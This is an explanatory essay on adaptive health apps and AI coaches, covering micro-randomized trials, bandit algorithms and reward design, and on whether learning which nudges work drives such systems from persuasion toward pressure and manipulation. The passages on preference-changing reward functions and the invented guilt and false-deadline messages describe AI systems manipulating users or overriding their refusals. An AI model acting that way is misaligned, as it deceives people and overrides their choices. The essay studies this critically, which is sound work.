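# Adaptive health assistants and resistant users: whether learning which nudges work leads to pressure or manipulation

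## Adaptive health assistants and how they are tested

Adaptive health assistants are phone apps and AI coaches that use data about a person to choose which health message to send, and when. The data come from step counters, location sensors, weather reports and short questionnaires on the phone. Researchers call the general design a just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI), a digital programme that uses current data about a person to decide whether, when and how to offer support. A 2024 scoping review, *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, found 62 of them, aimed at physical activity, diet, substance use, gambling, keeping to a treatment and other behaviours. Most of the studies (71%) tested whether the programme was workable and whether people would accept it, which suggests the field is young.

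Ruth, an invented user, has a desk job, and her doctor wants her to move more, so she signs up for a walking app. For about a week she goes out when the app suggests it, but then she starts ignoring the prompts that come after dinner. If the app learns from her behaviour, what does it learn to do when she ignores or refuses a suggestion? And if its designers reward it for changing her behaviour, does that reward push it from persuasion, which leaves the judgement to her, toward pressure or manipulation?

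### The parts of the system

The standard vocabulary comes from a framework by Inbal Nahum-Shani and colleagues. Dowling, Rodda and Merkouris used it to design two apps for people who want to gamble less, in *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* (2023). The framework has four components and two kinds of outcome, and each has a counterpart in Ruth's app. Her app resembles HeartSteps, a real walking programme for sedentary adults that Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues described in *Micro-Randomized Trials* (2015).

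A decision point is a moment when the system chooses whether to send a message. HeartSteps had five a day: the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. The researchers picked these times because their earlier data showed that people have regular chances to be active then.

The intervention options are what the system can do at such a moment. HeartSteps could suggest a walk, suggest getting up from the chair (to go to the water cooler, for example), or send nothing. Without the option to send nothing, a system would have to interrupt the user every time.

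Tailoring variables are the facts that guide the choice. HeartSteps used the time, the day of the week, the weather and the user's location. A decision rule connects these facts to an option. An invented rule for Ruth might suggest a ten-minute walk if she is at home after dinner and has sat still for an hour, and it is dry outside.

The outcomes have two time scales. The distal outcome is the programme's long-term goal, which in HeartSteps was to reach and then maintain 150 minutes of moderate activity a week. No single message can achieve that, so designers also define a proximal outcome, the near-term effect each message should have. Together, these effects should add up to the distal outcome. For a walking suggestion, the obvious candidate is the number of steps taken soon afterwards. The HeartSteps team first planned to count steps over the following hour and later settled on 30 minutes.

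Klasnja and colleagues acknowledge that using step count as the outcome was a judgement call. They could have measured whether the user did what the message suggested, but the only accurate way to find out was to ask, and asking adds to the user's burden (the annoyance, effort and interruption that messages cause). A question about walking also prompts the user to walk, which would distort the measurement. A step count requires no questions, and it can still pick up the message's effect if Ruth is told to walk round the block and tidies the garage instead.

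Whether support arrives "just in time" depends on the person's state. Dowling and colleagues, following the same framework, describe a state of vulnerability as a time when a person is susceptible to a bad outcome, and a state of opportunity as a time when an improvement is achievable. In their gambling app, the vulnerable moments are those of strong craving or low confidence. Ruth is vulnerable in a milder way when she sits down on the sofa after a day of sitting, and a free hour on a dry evening is an opportunity. Both states concern whether support would be useful. A state of receptivity is a time when the person is able, willing, or both, to receive and use that support.

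A person may be able to act on a suggestion but unwilling to, and that difference matters a great deal in Ruth's case. A phone can detect some kinds of inability. HeartSteps sent nothing while the user was driving or already walking, and a snooze button let people block suggestions for 2, 4, 8 or 12 hours. The researchers called all such moments "unavailable". It is much harder for a sensor to detect whether an available user wants the message.

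### Fixed rules and learning systems

Dowling and colleagues' gambling apps follow fixed rules that the designers wrote beforehand. Users get a few questions on their phones three times a day, at partly random moments, and those whose answers indicate a risky state are given an exercise or a planning task. If Ruth's app worked like this, she would get the same after-dinner prompt on day 40 as on day 1, even if she kept ignoring it.

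Good fixed rules are hard to write because theories of behaviour change mostly describe people over months, while a designer needs to know about a specific hour on a specific day. Klasnja and colleagues give the example of deciding how soon an app should lower a user's step goal after she starts to miss it. Existing theory isn't detailed enough to settle this, which is one reason developers turned to systems that work out the rule from data.

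A learning system needs a reward and a policy. The reward is the number the system tries to increase, such as steps walked in the half hour after a decision point. The policy is the rule that uses what is known about the user to choose a message or silence. A fixed rule is also a policy, but a learning system changes its policy with experience. It picks an option, records the reward that follows, updates its estimate of what that option is worth in that situation, and uses the new estimate to choose again. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* (Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off this creates. The system has to exploit the option that looks best so far, but it must also explore less certain ones, or it may settle early on a poor choice and never correct it.

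Suppose Ruth ignores the after-dinner prompt eight evenings in a row. The estimated value of that prompt falls, and the policy shifts toward whatever is estimated to produce more steps. Depending on the options the designers supplied and the reward they chose, it might send nothing in the evening, send a prompt earlier, or word it differently. The procedure described so far doesn't represent a refusal as such, and records a message that isn't followed by a walk only as a low reward.

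Methods of this kind usually assume that the same message in the same situation will keep producing about the same reward. Švihrová and colleagues point out that this assumption typically fails in behaviour change programmes, because the person is supposed to change. One remedy is to give recent observations more weight, so that Ruth's fifth week counts for more than her first.

*Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts the development of HeartSteps. The first version sent activity suggestions at random, for research. The second used a learning algorithm that aimed to increase the user's step count over the next 30 minutes. For the third, the team is replacing that target with people's feelings about physical activity, because recent evidence ties lasting exercise habits more closely to those feelings than to short bouts of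 walking.

An app can also learn when a user is receptive to prompts. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention to Promote Walking Behavior and Reduce Stationary Time*, a protocol published in January 2026, describes a six-week pilot with 18 people: two weeks of baseline, two weeks of just-in-time prompts, and two weeks in which the app times its prompts by what it has learned about when each user responds. For Ruth, this would probably mean fewer prompts after dinner, but it would not explain why she had stopped answering them.

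### The micro-randomized trial

An ordinary randomized trial gives a health app to one group, withholds it from another and compares the groups at the end. This shows whether the app as a whole works on average, but it gives little evidence about whether a particular message, such as one sent after dinner, has any effect, or whether it worked in week one and no longer does. Klasnja and colleagues proposed the micro-randomized trial to measure these effects. Each participant is randomized again at every decision point, so chance alone determines whether the app sends a message.

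Five decision points a day for 42 days give 210 randomizations per person, though the actual number is somewhat lower because the app skips moments when the user is unavailable. HeartSteps sent a suggestion with a probability of 40%, or about two a day. The researchers kept the probability below one half to reduce the burden on users.

In an invented example, Ruth is available at 150 of her 210 decision points. The assistant randomly sends her a message at 60 of these and nothing at the other 90. She averages 310 steps in the half hour after a message and 250 in the half hour after no message. Because the messages were assigned at random, the 60-step difference is an estimate of a message's effect. But that effect may change over the six weeks. If the difference was 140 steps in the first two weeks, 30 in the next two and 10 in the last two, the average would still be 60, even though the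 messages had almost stopped working by the end.

One person's step counts are too noisy to support such a conclusion, so a real trial pools many people. The trial can still be small because each participant is compared with herself. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that 43 participants would be enough to detect a small effect, even if they were available only half the time.

The fading effect in Ruth's figures is modeled on real data. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) analyzes the HeartSteps data, in which a suggestion increased steps over the next half hour by 66% on the first day but by only 16% around the middle of the study. Researchers can also use a micro-randomized trial to learn in which weather or at what hour a message helps, and whether it has a delayed effect. For example, someone who ignores a suggestion to walk to a salad bar may remember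 it the next day and go.

Randomizing moments doesn't show whether the app improves health in the long run, because everyone in the trial has the app and there is no group without it to compare them with after six weeks or a year. Extra walking in the half hour after a prompt can also be offset if the person sits more for the rest of the evening. Conversely, notifications with no immediate effect on behavior may still help later. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, a trial among people with high blood pressure published in January 2026, found that tailored notifications changed neither activity nor salt intake in the short term, but did get people to open the app more. The paper suggests that this engagement may explain some longer-term improvements, which still needs testing. To find out whether the app makes Ruth healthier next year, researchers need an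 ordinary trial that compares people who have the app with people who don't.

The estimated effect also applies only to those who are available at the time, which matters for people like her. Klasnja and colleagues warn that participants who find the app annoying may snooze it repeatedly and so drop out of the calculation. As the weeks pass, the estimate increasingly reflects the people who still tolerate the messages. A trial can therefore find a sizable effect late in the study while providing little evidence about users who resist.

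### Why people do not respond

The log records how many steps Ruth takes after a prompt, but not why she doesn't go for a walk. In week two, the prompt arrives while she is putting her son to bed and her phone is in her coat. In week five, she swipes it away unread because she has seen forty like it. In week six, she reads it, and she has time and the evening is dry, but she has decided that she doesn't want an app telling her how to spend her evenings. Each time she takes about 40 steps in the next half hour, so the log has the same entry for all three evenings, a message sent and 40 steps.

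Users do not do what the assistant suggests for three reasons, which are bad timing, unwillingness, and habituation, the fading of a message's effect with repetition. All of these users are resistant in the broad sense, though only the unwilling ones are resisting the suggestion.

Real users also report that prompts come at bad times or that they don't want to follow them. In *Development, implementation and evaluation of a smartphone application*, a trial with Indian office workers published in 2025, one woman complained that the prompts came at rigid times. If she missed one because of a meeting, the app did not detect that she had gone back to work. She wanted it to track how long she had been sitting. Another woman said she did not follow the prompts because "it's just an alarm" that told her what she must do. The fading effect in the HeartSteps data looks like habituation, but a growing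 number of unwilling users would produce the same curve.

Researchers can find it hard to tell why users disengage. In the Reach Out trial, which prompted patients from an emergency department to measure their blood pressure, those prompted daily engaged less than those prompted weekly. *Engagement in mHealth-Prompted Self-Measured Blood Pressure Monitoring*, a 2024 analysis, suggests habituation as a possible reason, but says low engagement could also signal frustration or dissatisfaction and leaves the question to later research.

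The simplest way to get more information is to ask, and some newer studies do. In *Exploring the Receptivity and Feasibility of Just-In-Time Support for Healthy Food Choices*, published in June 2026, people said after each prompt whether they were open to it at that place and at that time. Their answers identify bad moments quite well. A 2025 study of older adults with memory problems, *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention*, went further. Its chatbot asked in stages whether the person had already done the day's activity, whether they were willing to do it now, and later whether they had done it. But on an average day 19% of participants did not answer the first question, and their silence is as hard to interpret as Ruth's. Asking also brings back the burden the step counter was meant to avoid.

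Pausing a message for a few weeks might separate two of the causes. A worn-out message should regain some of its effect, while an unwelcome one probably would not. But a system has no incentive to run this test unless its designers build it in, because pausing a message means losing any extra steps it might have prompted.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the prompt came at a bad moment, the app should send it at a better one. If the message has worn out, fewer prompts or new wording may help. A system that learns only from step counts can arrive at either remedy without identifying the problem, and that may be good enough for Ruth in weeks two and five. In week six, however, she has already said no, and the same changes to timing and wording become ways of trying to change her mind.

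## How persuasion differs from pressure, manipulation and coercion

Once Ruth has decided not to walk, an app that keeps trying could give her a better reason or help her plan. It could also make her feel bad about refusing, mislead her or threaten her. Any of these might get her out of the house, but they affect her ability to decide for herself in very different ways.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes two ways to influence a person's decision, by changing her options or by changing how she understands them. Persuasion can do either, as long as it is open and leaves the choice to her. In the paper's example, a car dealership manager wants her sales team to work late. She can persuade them by arguing that summer shoppers stay out longer, so commissions will be higher, or by offering overtime pay, which they can turn down. If she threatens their jobs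 and they cannot afford to lose them, she coerces them, because they have no acceptable alternative. Coerced people know they are being coerced, and can say afterwards that they had no real choice.

Manipulation is harder to define, and the main accounts of it disagree about cases that come up in any health app.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which changes what people believe, feel or do without their awareness, usually by exploiting a weakness in how they make decisions. It doesn't require a lie or a bad outcome. In one of their cases, a martini lover who worries about gaining weight plans an evening of drinking, while agreeing that it is a bad idea. Friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker will see them, and the drinker stays sober for what seem to be private reasons. Susser and colleagues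 still count this as manipulation.

Suppose Ruth's app has learned that she walks more when a prompt arrives just after a phone call with her sister, because those calls upset her. The prompt, "Fancy some fresh air?", contains nothing false, but on this account the app manipulates her. An influence can be open even if she doesn't understand every mechanism behind it. Susser and colleagues point out that people who see a graphic warning on a cigarette packet can tell roughly why it is there and how it is meant to work. Ruth would expect a walking app to choose dry evenings, but not evenings when she is upset.

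The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a different test in 1996. He argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups this account with others that treat manipulation as trickery. By this test, the app manipulates Ruth if it tells her that one missed walk has undone a week's progress, or alarms her far more than a missed walk warrants. The prompt after the phone call is harder to fault, since its content is true and its tone is mild.

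On a third account, manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient isn't convinced but agrees because refusing would be awkward. An app can do something similar by sending a fourth reminder in one evening, even if every reminder is accurate and the user knows exactly what the app is doing.

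The accounts differ on whether a reminder that openly makes the user feel guilty is manipulative. In *Engaging Users in the Behavior Change Process With Digitalized Motivational Interviewing*, a study of a health app called Precious, one participant remembered a message from another sport app, "now you've missed your training session", and said it made them "feel somehow bad". Susser and colleagues deny that open guilt trips are manipulation. They argue that people who know they are being guilted either cannot resist, which is coercion, or can resist and have simply acted on a bad reason. For Noggle, the answer depends on whether the guilt is excessive. On the pressure account, the reminder is manipulative even if the guilt is deserved.

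The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because people ordinarily call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative, though these are easy to notice. Susser and colleagues' choice between coercion and bad reasons also seems incomplete. If Ruth walks to stop the reminders, the app has made staying in more unpleasant, but not so unpleasant that she has no acceptable alternative to walking. It therefore makes sense to call this kind of open influence pressure, and to keep "manipulation" for influence that bypasses or misleads a person's judgement. Some philosophers prefer a single definition that covers both trickery and pressure. That fits ordinary usage better, but it leaves open what the two have in common.

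Susser and colleagues also require manipulation to be intentional, which makes it unclear whether a learning system can manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different notifications and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. It could end up with notifications that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say such a system manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation by a lack of concern for whether the influence shows people reasons to act, so a system could meet his definition without intending anything. Another option is to hold the designers responsible if they took too little care. This seems the most useful answer for Ruth's app, because its designers chose the reward and can inspect what the policy has learned. If they see that it prompts her more on evenings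 when she is upset and leave it running, it is hard to say that nobody intended it.

### Seven messages to the same user

All the messages in this table are invented. Each reaches Ruth after dinner in week six, when she would rather stay in.

| Message | Kind of influence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You have 40 of this week's 150 minutes left. A brisk ten-minute walk counts." | Persuasion | The information is true, and she can use it or ignore it. |
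| "Would you like to pick two evenings for a walk, or turn evening prompts off?" | Persuasion | It helps her plan and makes refusing easy. |
| "You missed your walk again. You promised yourself you'd do this." | Pressure | Refusing now means feeling guilty. |
| "Still on the sofa?" (the fourth prompt of the evening) | Pressure | Refusing means another interruption. |
| "Last chance! Walk in the next 15 minutes or lose this week's progress." (untrue) | Manipulation | A false belief and needless alarm hurry her into a decision. |
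| "Fancy some fresh air?" (sent because a phone call has just upset her) | Manipulation | The words are harmless, but she doesn't know why the prompt came now. |
| "Reach 150 minutes by Sunday or lose your insurance discount." (true) | Coercion or pressure | It is coercion if she can't afford the insurance without the discount, and pressure if she can. |

The wording of the last message may not be enough to tell whether it is coercive. Susser and colleagues note that the threat of losing a job may be bearable for someone with other prospects but unbearable for someone without them. The same is true of the threat of losing the discount. If the app cannot take the discount away, the threat is also deceptive.

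True messages that exploit a known bias are harder to classify. *Changing patient preferences toward better trial recruitment* (Al, Hey and colleagues, 2023) discusses two from a trial that offered pregnant women help to quit smoking. An advertisement mentioned that over 2,000 future mothers had already visited the website, which appeals to the tendency to follow others. The website warned that women who didn't enrol might miss eight free counselling sessions, which appeals to the tendency to mind losing something more than one values gaining it. Together with other influences of this kind, the messages nearly tripled enrolment.

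Al and colleagues propose a "daily-life standard", under which such an influence is presumed acceptable if it resembles uncontroversial ones that people routinely meet, for example in advertising. Susser and colleagues are stricter. They found it plausibly manipulative for Minnesota to tell residents that 90% of them paid their taxes in order to get the rest to pay, because the message's purpose may have been hidden. The daily-life standard also fits an adaptive app poorly, because an ordinary advertisement is the same for everyone, while Ruth's app can try dozens of framings on her and keep whichever she finds hardest to resist.

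### Moments of weakness

A just-in-time programme is designed to detect moments of vulnerability. Dowling and colleagues' gambling app responds to a strong craving with an exercise, but a betting company with the same data could respond with a free bet. In a similar case, an Australian newspaper reported in 2017 on a leaked Facebook document that described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt insecure or worthless. Facebook denied that it targeted advertisements this way. Susser and colleagues conclude that the practice, if it took place, was manipulative beyond doubt.

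The exercise and the free bet arrive at the same moment, but the exercise helps the person do what they want to do despite the craving, while the free bet works only if they give in to it. The difference can be harder to identify in Ruth's case. Suppose she turns down prompts at seven, eight and nine, then goes for a walk at ten. The app may have found a time that suits her, or it may have found the point at which she is too tired to keep refusing. The philosopher Michael Cholbi has suggested that people whose resistance has worn down can form intentions that don't reflect their considered values.

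Pursuing a health programme's goal can harm some vulnerable users. Jacobs (2019), in *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, imagines Elisa, a young woman with exercise bulimia who uses the calorie counter MyFitnessPal. The app gives badges for meeting goals and lets users compare themselves with others, but for someone like Elisa, a rising score may mean that her condition is getting worse. Many people with eating disorders use the app and see it as contributing to their symptoms.

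Help can also create a new vulnerability, which Jacobs calls pathogenic. In her second case, Miriam, who is 88, uses a pill bottle that lights up when a dose is due. The company can share her record with relatives and carers if she agrees. Because she depends on them, she may not feel able to refuse, and she may worry that they will use the record to move her into a nursing home. She takes her pills more reliably but feels less in control of her life.

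Jacobs sets three conditions for technology of this kind. It must not significantly block or burden the user's options. The user must know that it is trying to influence her and by what means. She must also share the goal. Jacobs counts appeals to emotion and even peer pressure as persuasion if they meet these conditions, which is a broader use of the term than the one here. The guilt message in the table may still fail the first condition, and the prompt after the phone call fails the second. Whether Ruth still shares the goal depends on what she is refusing.

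### Earlier and present wishes

Ruth chose the goal when she signed up, but now she is turning down the means of reaching it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a sharper conflict. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

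The argument for the earlier choice is that people often make it with a clear head, knowing they will be tempted later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to return. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may be protecting the decision she made. Many would say the friend does right on balance, but helping her honestly would still have been better. The example therefore gives some support to holding people to their goals, but much less to using whatever methods work.

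The argument for honouring Ruth's present refusal is that she has to live with the prompts and now knows what they are like, whereas at sign-up she could only guess. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulating people toward their own goals still imposes an end on them, because it denies them the freedom to choose whether and how to pursue those goals. Jacobs holds that users must be able to withdraw consent easily at any time. When a reviewer objected that this could undermine the persistence that behaviour change requires, Jacobs granted the point but put voluntary use first. Leaving is also harder than it looks for some users, such as an employee who would have to repay the cost of an app that her employer provided.

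Jacobs separates consent into four parts: the goal, the persuasive techniques, the individual messages and the use of data. This removes much of the conflict in Ruth's case. She can refuse evening prompts and still want to walk more, and the app respects both decisions if it stops the prompts and keeps her weekly goal on the screen. She agreed to "reminders" in week one, but not to being made to feel guilty. Alice is a harder case because she asked in advance for her later wishes to be overruled, which Ruth did not do.

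A deeper problem is that a successful programme changes the preferences by which people judge it. In the usual mathematical model of a learning system, one fixed reward function scores every action. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's state of mind, written θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can change θ, so designers have to choose which θ to use when scoring those actions, and the model doesn't determine that choice.

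An invented example shows how much this matters. At sign-up, Ruth would have rated a week of insistent prompts at +2. In the week she refuses, she rates it at −3. Suppose one such week is enough to change her mind, and she rates every later week at +2 again. If the app stops prompting her, each week scores 0. The scores for continuing the prompts over ten weeks are as follows.

| Whose judgement counts | Name of the objective | Score for pushing on |
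|---|---|---|
| Ruth at sign-up | Initial reward | 10 × 2 = +20 |
| Ruth as she is in each week | Real-time reward | −3 + (9 × 2) = +15 |
| Ruth at the end | Final reward | 10 × 2 = +20 |
| Ruth when she refuses | Privileged reward | 10 × (−3) = −30 |

Real-time reward still recommends pushing Ruth, even though using what she wants now as the measure seems respectful, because the gains after she changes her mind outweigh one bad week. Carroll and colleagues show the same pattern in an example where a system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. The first push loses 100 points and each later one gains 100, so the total becomes positive at the third step. A system that looks only two weeks ahead would leave Ruth alone, since its total for pushing her would be −3 + 2 = −1. However, short horizons don't remove every bad incentive, because some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, increase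 reward immediately.

Ruth's refusal prevails only under the last objective in the table, and only because the designers decided beforehand that it should. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to inaction. It would rule out the prompts, because Ruth at sign-up and Ruth in week six disagree about them, and it would probably rule out much useful coaching too.

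We also can't tell from the numbers whether Ruth changed for the better. She may have found that she enjoys evening walks, or come to feel guilty whenever she sits down. In both cases she approves of the prompts by week ten. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, in which an influence can look sinister or welcome depending on the story attached to the same mathematics.

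For an app like Ruth's, her current refusal should usually take priority. An evening on the sofa does little harm and she can change her mind tomorrow, whereas letting the app overrule her creates an incentive to influence her preferences.

### What controlling language does

Pushing can also backfire by provoking reactance, the urge to do the opposite when people feel their freedom is threatened. Researchers usually measure reactance through anger and negative thoughts about a message. In a typical experiment, some people read an appeal with commands such as "must" or "have to", and others read one with suggestions such as "could" or "consider".

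*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies. Controlling language raised reactance (r = .20) and anger (r = .21). These correlations are small. An r of .20 means the wording accounts for about 4% of the variation in reactance. Anger (r = −.23) and negative thoughts (r = −.18) were both associated with weaker persuasion. Framing a message around gains or losses made no significant difference to reactance (r = −.02), so designers probably could not rely on complaints and irritation to detect loss framing like that on the stop-smoking website.

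A second meta-analysis, *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), covered only health messages, with 35 studies and 10,658 people. It found broadly the same chain, from threatening language to a sense of threatened freedom, then to reactance and weaker persuasion, but the results varied widely between studies. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the last link was fairly weak and that the number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted.

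Softer wording isn't always better. In *The effects of choice and autonomy-supportive language in health messages* (2024), 218 people read an online message about exercise and cancer prevention. Researchers randomly varied whether it used language that supported the reader's autonomy and whether it offered a choice. The choice had no effect, and the supportive language lowered people's intention to exercise, though it reduced negative thoughts more among readers with a strong need for autonomy. Ruth may well be one of those readers, but an app that learned from the average user would drop the supportive language.

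Another remedy is to remind people that the decision is theirs. *Reducing Psychological Reactance to Health Promotion Messages* tested this with 394 people, using appeals about exercise or nutrition. The reminder reduced reactance to threatening appeals by about the same amount whether it came before or after them. This helps designers who sincerely want to leave the choice to users, but a system designed only to increase step counts could also use "it's up to you" to make a pushy message easier to accept.

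These findings are only a weak reason for a learning system to avoid pressure. Controlling language irritates people, and irritated people are somewhat harder to persuade, but the effects are small enough that a guilt message could still produce more walking on average. The exercise experiment measured intentions after a single message, so it can't show what two hundred prompts would do.

### Signs of each kind of influence

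Ruth's step count alone doesn't show how an app influences her. If the app persuades her, she can say why she went for a walk, and her reasons will match what the app told her. She can also easily turn a suggestion down. The best test is to tell her how the app chose the message. If it persuaded her, she should still be about as willing to walk as she was before.

The signs of pressure are irritation, snoozed prompts and walks taken to make the reminders stop. Questionnaires can detect some of these. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, an online trial with 4,013 participants, asked people whether the message "tried to pressure me" and whether it made them feel annoyed or angry. Coercion is also easy for its target to recognise. Ruth would say she walks for the insurance discount, and would probably stop if the threat of losing it went away.

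Manipulation is the hardest to detect, because the person may have no complaint. Participants in the same trial were asked whether the message "tried to manipulate me", but people can only say yes if they noticed. Better signs are a false belief, such as thinking that a week's progress is about to vanish, or a user changing their mind after learning why a prompt came when it did. Al and colleagues recommend measuring regret, comfort with the decision and dropout, and regard regret as a powerful indicator that a choice was not autonomous. But a manipulated person may feel no regret. In a second version of Carroll and colleagues' example, the assistant learns that soothing Alice's health worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with her unhealthy diet, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

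People can experience two messages differently yet behave the same way, so measuring only behaviour can miss the difference. *Does messaging matter?* randomly assigned inactive young women to different exercise messages. Warnings about appearance, such as weight gain, tended to provoke more reactance than warnings about health, but the women's attitudes, intentions and self-reported exercise did not change.

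Suppose Ruth walks 900 steps on each of four evenings. She walks on Monday because she likes the plan she made, on Tuesday because she wants the reminders to stop, on Wednesday because she believes a false deadline, and on Thursday because she is afraid of losing her insurance. The app records a message and 900 steps each time, so if its reward is the step count, Monday's message scores no higher than the other three.

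## How the system learns which message works on whom

Which of these messages Ruth's app ends up sending depends on how it learns, and on what its designers count as success.

Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) report in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* that trials of such programmes mostly use contextual bandits. These learning systems use only the current situation and the immediate reward, and do not model later effects. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines also has to find out which one pays best.

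### One learning cycle

*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes how the learning version of HeartSteps worked. At each decision point, the system observed the user's state, including their availability, their location, how much they had used the app the day before, how variable their steps had been at that hour, and how many messages they had recently received. The algorithm then chose whether to send a suggestion. Its reward was the logarithm of the user's step count over the next half hour, so that one long walk would not outweigh all the other data. It updated its estimates each night.

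Those estimates come from a simple model. The expected reward is a baseline for the situation, plus an extra amount, f(s)·β, if the app sends a message. Here f(s) is a list of numbers describing the situation s, and β is a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the estimated effect of sending a message in that situation.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Ruth's app considers only whether it is after dinner. It currently estimates that a message adds 50 steps before dinner and 20 fewer after, so f(s)·β after dinner is 50 − 20 = 30 steps. These weights are uncertain, so the app keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of β.

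Thompson sampling uses that uncertainty to make the choice. The system draws one β at random from its current distribution and sends the message if f(s)·β is above zero for that draw. The chance of sending is therefore the probability that the message has a positive effect, given what the system has learned so far:

P(send) = P(f(s)·β > 0)

If the estimate for Ruth's evening is 30 steps with a standard deviation of 40, this probability is about 77%.

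Three weeks later, Ruth has ignored nearly every after-dinner prompt. The estimated effect of a prompt has fallen to 0 steps, with a standard deviation of 20, so the probability of sending one is 50%. Plain Thompson sampling doesn't favor sending nothing, because a useless message doesn't lower her step count.

Designers can make a system favour staying silent when a message's benefit is doubtful. MiWaves, a programme to help young adults cut down on cannabis, sends a message with a probability of 30% when its estimated effect is about zero (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). HeartSteps lowered the probability to 20% whenever the chance of a benefit was one half or less. It also measured benefit against a threshold instead of zero, which was meant to reflect the delayed harm of frequent messages. But both programmes kept the probability between 20%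 and 80%, so neither could stop sending messages altogether. A HeartSteps user who never responded would still have got a suggestion at about one in five available moments, or up to one a day on average.

Epsilon-greedy choice, a simpler method, takes the option with the highest estimate except in a small share of cases, ε, when it picks at random. If ε is 10%, Ruth's app sends the evening prompt 95% of the time when its estimated effect is +1 step and 5% of the time when it is −1. With the same standard deviation of 20, Thompson sampling would send it 52% and 48% of the time. Thompson sampling explores most when the estimates are uncertain, while epsilon-greedy explores at the same rate however much data it has. Gonzalez and colleagues say that trials favour Thompson sampling because its choices are probabilistic, which allows researchers to estimate the messages' effects afterwards.

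Neither method, in its basic form, accounts for effects after the reward window. *Addressing people's current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm*, a paper on a virtual coach, gives the example of Janine, who wants her friend Martha to take up running. Martha has no running shoes, so Janine should probably start by telling her how to buy some, even if that means no exercise this week. A bandit rewarded for this week's exercise would get no reward for that advice. Švihrová and colleagues still prefer bandits to methods that model the long run, because bandits learn faster from the little data available early on, when users are most likely to leave. Ignoring later effects can also favour pressure. If a guilt message gets Ruth to walk tonight but makes her delete the app next month, the bandit's reward reflects only the walk.

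### What counts as success

Steps are at least a form of the behaviour a walking app is meant to change. Other programmes can't measure their target as quickly, so they use a proxy as the reward.

MiWaves made decisions twice a day for 122 people aged 18 to 25 over 30 days. Its algorithm earned 0 points when a participant neither opened the app nor completed a check-in, 1 point when they browsed the app for more than ten seconds without completing a check-in, and 2 when they completed one. It earned the maximum of 3 when the participant also reported in the check-in that they had thought about or used an idea from the messages. The algorithm used data on cannabis use to make its decisions, but the reward did not include cannabis use. Ghosh and colleagues state that this design assumes more engagement will lead to less cannabis use. *reBandit* (2024), an earlier paper on the algorithm, adds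 that researchers need engagement to assess the programme's effectiveness after the study.

If that assumption is wrong, the system learns from the reward to hold people's attention. Someone who uses cannabis every day and completes every check-in earns at least 2 points each time, while someone who quits and stops opening the app earns 0. The pilot limited this risk because its algorithm decided only whether to send a message. *It felt more real* (Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) found that participants generally liked the timing and frequency. A system that also chose the wording could learn to send whatever makes people feel they ought to answer "yes".

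LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure, used a different proxy. Its app could send a notification when a participant arrived at a grocery store or restaurant, and the algorithm's reward was whether the participant used the app within 30 minutes. The real aim was to get participants to choose food with less salt, which no sensor can detect. Gonzalez and colleagues decided against asking participants about their choices each time because it would burden them, many answers would be missing, and the rest might be inaccurate.

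This reward could teach the system to get people to open the app whether or not they eat less salt. One can happen without the other, as in *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*. Gonzalez and colleagues were more concerned about participants who succeed. By the last month, these participants may choose low-salt food without the app, and the algorithm may then send them fewer messages than would be useful. The team accepted this because people can get used to frequent messages and find them a burden. The error is fairly harmless because it results in fewer messages, but it also means that the algorithm can't distinguish someone who no longer needs help from someone who has refused it.

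### When guilt works on a minority

Rewarding the right behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. In an invented example, a walking app can offer planning help, send a guilt message or stay silent, and it counts the extra steps that follow. Planning help has no effect on the one user in ten who is resistant.

| Option | Other users (90%) | Resistant users (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning help | 120 | 0 | 108 |
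| Guilt message | 60 | 150 | 69 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the app has to send everyone the same message, planning help beats the guilt message by 108 steps to 69. The app would stop sending the guilt message after some early exploration.

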